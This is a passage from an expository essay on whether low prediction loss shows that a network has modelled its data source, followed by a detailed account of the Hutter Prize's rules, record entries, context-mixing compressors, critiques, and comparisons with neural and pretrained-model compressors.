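Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared networks that predicted almost equally well. In one experiment, an artificial grammar generated all the sentences, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible log loss. The networks had to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. Their log losses don't add up to a code length, because the networks didn't predict each word from the earlier ones, but we can still ask whether the networks have modelled the source. The researchers then tested how well a linear classifier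 could identify the grammar's hidden symbols from each network's activity.

The researchers trained one network normally and another with an added goal meant to worsen its performance on such tests without raising its loss. They also calculated the results for a lookup table that stored the correct probabilities for every possible sentence.

| Predictor | Log loss above the minimum | Accuracy on hidden symbol A | Accuracy on hidden symbol B |
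|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.25% | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil the tests | 0.31% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 0 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table predicts perfectly, but its output is the worst place to look for the grammar's hidden symbols. Normal training produced something more useful for finding them than correct probabilities. Accuracy also kept improving after the loss levelled off, and larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

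Liu and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. They prove that the random variation in gradient descent pushes networks towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. They also analyse a toy language whose sentences contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can fill in a hidden bracket by counting the difference between the two kinds, which takes two artificial neurons, or by combining many random features. Both methods predict perfectly, but the flattest solution uses counting, and only counting transfers to measuring the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

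In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied small networks that each draw one picture by converting a point's coordinates into its colour. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

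The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, the left and right halves share most of their calculations from an early stage, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight might open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues count a network as having a good model if it represents each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps unrelated features separate.

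The network was trained on every point of a single picture, the skull, so it did not need to use the symmetry to fill in missing parts. The evidence that large language models have the same problem is weaker. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the sum wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese.

### Incomplete compression or an open inner model

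One explanation for the failures is that the networks were not yet optimal compressors of broad data, and that better compressors would have to contain the missing models. Networks trained on varied routes or random Othello games did better, which supports this explanation. Vafa's theorem also supports it. If a correct model is defined by the sequences a network allows, perfect prediction after every legal history guarantees a correct model. A network can then fail only if it predicts imperfectly or meets histories that its data didn't cover.

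The other explanation is that even perfect prediction doesn't determine the inner model. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes a related argument in philosophy, that compression always reflects some sensitivity to structure but doesn't determine what the compressor understands. The lookup table is the clearest case, since its predictions can't be improved. The orbit networks are a less artificial case, in which the better predictor had the worse representation of the force. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, just as it wouldn't distinguish between causal models that give every observation the same probability.

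An experiment could separate the two explanations if the data were broad enough for the rival models to make different predictions. Simulated planets that pull strongly on one another would be suitable, because their orbits are not exact ellipses. If the size of the measurement errors were known, researchers could estimate the lowest possible log loss and train many kinds of network to approach it. They could then edit the networks' activity and test them on new tasks that require the force law. If the failures disappeared as the loss approached its minimum, whatever the design or training method, incomplete compression would be the better explanation. If networks with the same near-minimal loss still differed on these tests, good prediction alone would not be enough to show that a network had modelled the source.

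For narrow data, the grammar experiment supports the view that good prediction does not determine which model a network has learned. But it compares only log losses, not full code lengths, which also include the length of the predictor. A lookup table for the 10^30 possible ten-word sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary would be far too long to compete with the grammar. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a low training loss guarantees a model of the source than against the claim that the best compressor contains one.

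Flatness indirectly supports this distinction, because weights whose exact values matter little take fewer bits to describe. In another of Liu and Xie's comparisons, the normally trained network was more than twice as flat as the one with the spoiling goal, and identified hidden symbols with 55.7% accuracy, compared with 50.2%. Its shorter description may be connected with its better representation of the grammar. But larger networks were also flatter, despite having more weights to describe, so researchers would have to measure the full code lengths to find out.

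## The Hutter Prize: rules, records and what they measure

The Hutter Prize pays anyone who can shorten the complete description of one file of Wikipedia text, including the program that restores the file. It is the best-known contest that counts the length of the program. A lookup table can have the lowest possible log loss, but it can't win such a contest because the length of the table counts too.

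### The rules

The file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. According to the Hutter Prize FAQ, about 75% of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and XML, which marks where titles, dates and articles begin and end. *About the Test Data* shows a highly compressible region in the middle, where articles of about 3,000 bytes repeat many of the same short strings. Many of these articles are descriptions of American towns that a bot wrote from census tables.

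An entrant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into a self-extracting archive, a program that recreates the file without any input. The score S is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. Neither program may use a network connection or an outside dictionary.

Hutter counts the compressor's size so that nobody can prepare the archive by hand or on a supercomputer and submit only the result. Entrants may submit a separate decompressor, but its size counts twice unless it is the same program as the compressor. Without this rule, a compressor could output an empty archive while the decompressor held all the compressed data.

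The Hutter Prize rules allow each program 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a speed test. That is about 49 hours on one core of the contest's Windows test laptop. The FAQ still mentions 100 hours, but the table of records gives a limit of 50, in line with the rules. Programs may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Hutter has sometimes been flexible about time. In 2021, when the limit was 50,000/T, he accepted an entry that took 67 hours on a machine where the limit was 60, according to an email exchange between Hutter and Mahoney (2021), *Re: HKCP Time*.

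A fixed limit is necessary because a theoretical penalty for slow programs would be too small to matter. Under Levin's measure, a program that takes 30 days would be only 21 bits worse than one that takes a second. Hutter also wants to reward ideas rather than spending on hardware. One early winner had to cycle about 8 kilometres to reach a computer with even 512 MB of memory.

The award is

Z × (L − S)/L,

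where L is the previous record and Z is €500,000. At the latest listed record, each euro requires a saving of about 222 bytes. The smallest award is €5,000, so an entry must improve the record by at least 1%, or about 1.1 million bytes. Z doesn't shrink after an award.

### Five per cent in five years

The contest began with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of enwik9. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards for that file between 2006 and 2017, and the record fell from 18.3 to 15.3 million bytes. In 2020, Hutter switched to the larger file and increased the prize fund tenfold. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists these records for enwik9:

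| Date | Winner | Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per byte of enwik9 | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | Baseline |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
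| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |

The record fell by 5.0% in all. In mid-2026, the 2024 entry was still the latest on the prize's list of winners. Two programs that extend the 2024 entry, cmix-lex and cmix-obias, were not on the list. The cmix-obias page presents that program as a prize submission but gives no total size. There is no evidence yet that either program has set a record.

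Progress has been faster on the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same file but offers no prize money. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who wrote the Hutter Prize's original baseline program, runs it. It ranks programs by the combined size of the archive and decompressor, leaving out the compressor, and has no fixed limits on time or hardware. In March 2026 the best total was 107.26 million bytes. By 19 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a program called cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 million, almost 17% less.

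A similar score in the Hutter Prize would earn about €97,000, but cmix-neif may not qualify. It took 49 hours on four processor cores. If the time limit is based on the four-core speed score, a program like this would have only 15 hours on the test laptop.

### Hundreds of small predictors

The prizewinning programs descend from PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney started. They predict the file one bit at a time, so each character takes eight predictions, and pass the predictions to an arithmetic coder. Their central technique is context mixing, a family of methods for combining predictors (Mahoney, *Data Compression Explained*, 2010).

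Each predictor uses a different part of the past text as its context. One might use the last three characters, another the current word and the one before it, and another the longest earlier passage that matches the latest text. Each predictor then uses what followed the same context before to estimate the probability that the next bit is a one. Many predictors are poor on their own but can still help if they are right where others are wrong.

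The mixer converts each probability pᵢ to its log odds, ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), multiplies it by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and converts the sum back to a probability p. Suppose one predictor assigns a probability of 99% to the next bit being a 1, and another has no information and assigns 50%. An ordinary average would be 74.5%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so with weights of 1 the mixer gives 99%. If the next bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.014 bits instead of 0.425.

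After each bit, the mixer adjusts the weights:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · (y − p) · ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

Here y is the bit that occurred, 0 or 1, and η is a small learning rate. The update is gradient descent on the log loss, with one step per bit. If a one occurs, predictors that favoured it gain weight and those that favoured a zero lose weight. In effect, the mixer is a very small neural network that trains during compression, and the whole program is a prequential code.

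Programs usually keep several sets of weights and choose among them by context. A predictor that works well inside a table can then have a high weight there and a low one in ordinary prose. The programs also include a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in order and keeps a summary of it. One small LSTM compressor reaches only 174.0 million bytes by itself on Mahoney's benchmark, but its predictions improve compression when combined with those based on counts. In cmix-obias, a 76% speed improvement allowed a larger LSTM within the time limit.

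Before prediction starts, the programs rewrite the file in a form that is easier to predict. A dictionary transform replaces common words with short codes. If related words have similar codes, a predictor that uses only the first part of a code can treat them as a group. Another transform rearranges Wikipedia's markup. The programs also reorder the articles so that those on similar subjects are close together and what the mixer has just learned remains useful. The decompressor must undo all of this, and any tables it needs count towards the score. The notes for *fx2-cmix*, the 2024 winner, list among its main changes a better article order, new language processing and new versions of both kinds of transform.

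### Format, language or knowledge

Judging whether these programs have modelled the source of the text requires knowing which regularities they exploit. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, doubts that anyone knows. The winners might be learning syntax, meaning or only formatting, and many rely on XML structure and the conventions of the English Wikipedia.

The programs' design supports that doubt. For fx-cmix, Orav added predictors that depend on the enclosing bracket or quotation mark, the column of a table, and the type of link or template. These help whatever an article is about. For one text predictor from the same line of programs, the dictionary and Wikipedia transforms cut the file to 594 million bytes before prediction. The version without the transforms compressed the file to 135.0 million bytes, and a neighbouring version with them compressed it to 126.1 million. That saving of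 8.9 million bytes is larger than the total fall in the prize record since 2019, though the 2019 baseline already used transforms of this kind. The figures don't separate the saving on words from the saving on markup.

Hutter's FAQ uses a passage about HTML and XML with twelve words missing to argue that understanding also saves bits. Someone who knows no English could guess a few of the words from repeated patterns, such as the names of the two formats. Grammar is enough for some others, and one requires counting the types in a list and writing "two". The rest require knowledge of markup languages. A program that could fill all the gaps would need fewer bits for the passage than one that only matched strings.

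The example shows that knowledge improves compression, but patterns that occur often affect the score more. Suppose grammar leaves ten equally likely numbers for the gap, and understanding reduces them to one. That saves 3.3 bits once. A program would need about 2.7 million separate insights of this size to improve the record by 1%. A formatting rule that saved 3.3 bits on every line of a long table would soon save more than most facts about the world.

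An entry's score can also benefit from knowledge that is in neither the compressor nor the decompressor. For example, an entrant could order the articles by using a large language model to group them by subject. The entry's measured size would include the order but not the language model.

Hutter replies that people made the markup too, that it is part of human knowledge, and that the file contains enough natural text to make compression a hard AI problem whatever else is in it. This is a reasonable defence of the file as a long-term target, but it doesn't show where the latest 1% gain came from. To find out, researchers would have to add up the log loss separately for markup, common words, names and facts, and compare successive winners on each.

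### Tuning to one file

The rules allow a program to fail on every file except enwik9. Fraser argues that entries could therefore heavily overfit the file, and suspects that recent winners do, although PAQ8 apparently does not.

Hutter expects the main progress to come from programs that learn their rules from the text, since listing thousands of rules by hand takes space. Such programs should compress other texts well too. He adds that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to beat people on this file would be worthwhile.

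The scoring rule prevents one kind of overfitting, because every table and setting adds to S. The compressor and the decompressor's code take up a few hundred thousand bytes each, so they can't contain the 5.9 million bytes that winners have saved since 2019. Those savings must come from real regularities in enwik9.

But some regularities in this file may not appear in other texts. Entrants can test thousands of combinations of memory table size, learning rate and contexts on the same text, and the best settings take only a few bytes to write down. Settings that are ideal for bot-written articles about towns don't help compress a novel. Running the successive winners with the same settings on a different text of the same length would show how much of the 5% carries over. A better test would use text that people wrote after the programs were finished.

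Hutter doesn't use a hidden test file in the contest itself because Wikipedia text is public, so an entrant could train on it, and nobody could be sure that a secret file had not leaked. Counting the program's length avoids both problems. The drawback is that a record directly measures only how compactly the program describes one known file, and its performance on new text has to be inferred.

### Mahoney's argument from the Turing test

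The main argument for treating text compression as a test of intelligence comes from Mahoney. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argues that an ideal compressor for such conversations would contain everything a machine needs to pass the test.

Let P(x) be the probability that a conversation between people begins with the text x. If the conversation so far is Q, a person gives the reply A with probability

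P(A|Q) = P(QA)/P(Q),

where QA is Q followed by A. An ideal compressor has a code length of −log₂ P(x) for every x, so it determines these probabilities. A machine could use them to choose its replies at random, and its replies would then have exactly the same distribution as a person's. Nobody could do better than guess, whatever they asked.

The argument is valid for an ideal compressor, and we can calculate how close to ideal a real one must be. Suppose a compressor uses, on average, only 0.1 bits more than the ideal code to encode all of one side's replies in a conversation. By a general form of the inequality in Solomonoff's proof, the judge can then be right at most 59% of the time. But if the excess is 0.01 bits per character and the replies contain 5,000 characters, the total is 50 bits, and the inequality no longer limits the judge's accuracy. A few tell-tale mistakes would be enough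 for the judge to identify the machine. An excess of 0.01 bits per byte is about 1.1% of the 2024 record, roughly the smallest improvement that earns a prize.

The test also depends on the questions the judge asks, while a compression score averages over the text in the file. An encyclopedia contains few conversations, and a judge may ask things that nobody would write there. Even a compressor with the exact distribution of Wikipedia articles would treat a question as part of an article and continue the article.

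Mahoney's conclusion supports the view that ideal compression is sufficient for humanlike conversation. It doesn't show how the compressor works inside, or that every machine that passes the test must compress well. A machine could pass by keeping to one convincing style, yet compress poorly because it gives very low probabilities to the many other ways people write.

### How well people predict English

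A comparison with human readers would make the scores easier to interpret. Shannon tried to measure human prediction in 1951 by having people guess a text one letter at a time and recording how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin who always guessed in the same order as the reader could reconstruct the text from these numbers alone, so their entropy is an upper limit on the entropy of the text.

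The number of guesses doesn't show how confident the reader was, so the method gives a range of bits per letter. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%. The reader may have faced odds of 80 to 20 on every letter, which works out to 0.72 bits per letter. But the record of guesses would be the same if the reader was certain 60% of the time and evenly torn between two letters the other 40%, which works out to only 0.4 bits.

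Shannon's estimates for English ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Hutter's FAQ multiplies the lower figure by a billion characters to suggest that people might compress enwik9 to 75 million bytes. The higher figure gives 162.5 million bytes, which compressors beat long ago. The 2024 prizewinner compresses the file to 0.886 bits per byte, and cmix-neif compresses it to 0.715.

Nobody has measured how well people predict enwik9, so 75 million bytes can't be treated as the point where a program overtakes human readers. Shannon's readers worked with ordinary prose in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, whereas a quarter of enwik9 is markup and similar material, and the rest contains capitals, punctuation and foreign names. A program can also remember every earlier article exactly, which no reader can. Some of these differences would raise the figure and others would lower it.

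### Why the compression is lossless

Contestants must reproduce every character, which may seem to reward the wrong ability, since people remember the meaning of an article and forget its exact wording. Hutter answers that adding a table of corrections can make any lossy compressor lossless. Spelling mistakes are rare in the file, and encoding truly random errors takes the same number of bits for all contestants. Some apparent errors also contain information. For example, a writer who confuses y and z may be using a German keyboard, and a program that connected such mistakes with the subject of the article would save bits.

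The unpredictable part of the file adds the same number of bytes to every entry, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the percentage differences between entries smaller. If 75 million bytes of the file really were unpredictable, the 2024 winner would have had about 35.8 million bytes left to save. Its gain of 1.8 million bytes would then be nearly 5% of its predecessor's avoidable length, compared with the official figure of 1.6%. We don't know the true minimum, so we can't calculate from a score what share of the file's structure a program has found.

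Some of the bits in an archive also encode the writer's choice of wording, which has little to do with knowledge. If two programs represent the same facts equally well, the one that better predicts whether the writer chose "large" or "big" will produce the shorter archive. This ability is relevant to Mahoney's argument, because a machine must reproduce human style to pass for a person, but it makes archive size a worse measure of understanding alone.

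### Networks that learn while they compress

Hutter proposes using a prequential code for large networks because it leaves the trained weights out of the archive. Those weights can take up more space than enwik9, so a network that had to include them would seem to have no chance in this contest.

Fabrice Bellard's compressor nncp leaves all the prediction to a neural network, either an LSTM or a transformer. Bellard (2019) pointed out in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors at the time used neural networks mostly to mix the statistics of many hand-coded models. A later version, nncp 3.2, reached 107.26 million bytes and led Mahoney's benchmark in March 2026, ahead of the full version of cmix at 108.24 million. It needed 67 hours on a GPU, so it isn't eligible for the Hutter Prize.

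*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a newer program that combines this method with a small amount of earlier training. Its transformer has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 326 million bytes, three times the size of the finished archive. The archive includes only a starter network, reduced to 4.33 million bytes. The starter network's two trained layers supply the starting weights for all twelve layers of the full network.

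The version with no starter came to 105.98 million bytes, and the starter reduced the total to 105.39 million. The starter took up 4.33 million bytes but shortened the compressed text by about 4.9 million. He also tried a larger starter with six layers, which predicted better and cut the compressed text to 99.17 million bytes, but its weights took up so much space that the total was larger than with no starter.

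When He gave Wikipedia's XML labels their own symbols in the same experiments, compression got worse, which suggests that hand-built help with markup isn't always useful to a network that can learn the markup itself. Still, in this contest, hand-built models add a lot to what a network learns from a billion bytes. All twelve programs that ranked above tufazip in November 2026 combined a transformer with hand-built models. Tufazip takes about a week on two of Nvidia's B200 chips, while cmix-neif produces a much smaller archive in two days on an ordinary processor.

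### Networks that arrive already trained

Other compressors use a trained language model that the sender and receiver are assumed to have already. Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, reports compressing enwik8 to 11.74% of its original size, or 0.939 bits per byte, by combining a small language model with other predictors. That is 23% smaller than the 15.28 million bytes of the last prizewinner for enwik8, but it doesn't include the language model. If the model took up more than about 3.5 million bytes, including it would make Nacrith's total larger than the prizewinner's.

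The effect of counting a model's size is easier to see with *ts_zip*, another program from Bellard's site, whose language model has 169 million parameters. It compresses enwik9 to 135.4 million bytes. Even at one byte per parameter, including the model would raise the total to 304 million, only a little below gzip's 323 million. Counting model size also reverses Delétang and colleagues' results with much larger models.

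A model's training data may also include the test file. Language models are usually trained on Wikipedia, and enwik8 has been public since 2006. Tacconelli therefore tested Nacrith on a document published after its model's training data ended, and Nacrith needed only 0.723 bits per byte. That is good evidence that the program doesn't depend on memorised text. But the new document may have been easier to predict than enwik8, so we still don't know how much of the saving on enwik8 came from training on the same articles.

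Leaving out the weights makes sense if two people already have the same model and want to exchange many files. They need to share the model only once, and each new file then takes only as many bits as the model's log loss on it. The prize measures how much a program can learn from a single file when it starts with almost nothing. Nacrith's score and a prize record therefore measure different things, even when both are in bits per byte.

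### A billion bytes may be too few

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has objected that the prize's scale excludes the methods that matter most. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the savings offset it only after 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 800 terabytes, of text. On enwik9, the same saving would offset only 1.25 million extra bytes in the model.

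For a fixed file, then, the shortest total code may come from a small model with little built-in knowledge, even if a much larger model would give a shorter total for a library of text. He's six-layer starter saved 6.8 million bytes of compressed text compared with starting from nothing, but the total was still longer once the starter's own size was included. With ten billion bytes of similar text, the same starter would add only a tenth as much per byte.

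If a network trains during compression, its weights don't add to the compressed size, but it can learn only what a billion bytes can teach. A language model that has read trillions of words may know a chemical fact from thousands of textbooks. If enwik9 mentions the fact once, a network that starts untrained can't use it until after that mention. Hutter says larger sources would be appropriate if enwik9 proves too small to represent human knowledge. But a larger file would also need more computing time, and one of the contest's main aims is to keep computing requirements low.

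Some newer contests limit model size differently. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which began in March 2026, the code and compressed weights together had to fit into 16 million bytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight GPUs. OpenAI ranked the entries by bits per byte on a separate set of web pages. Within the size limit, an entry's size didn't affect its score. A network of 15 million bytes and one of a million bytes would tie if they predicted equally well, while in the Hutter Prize the smaller one would win by 14 million bytes.
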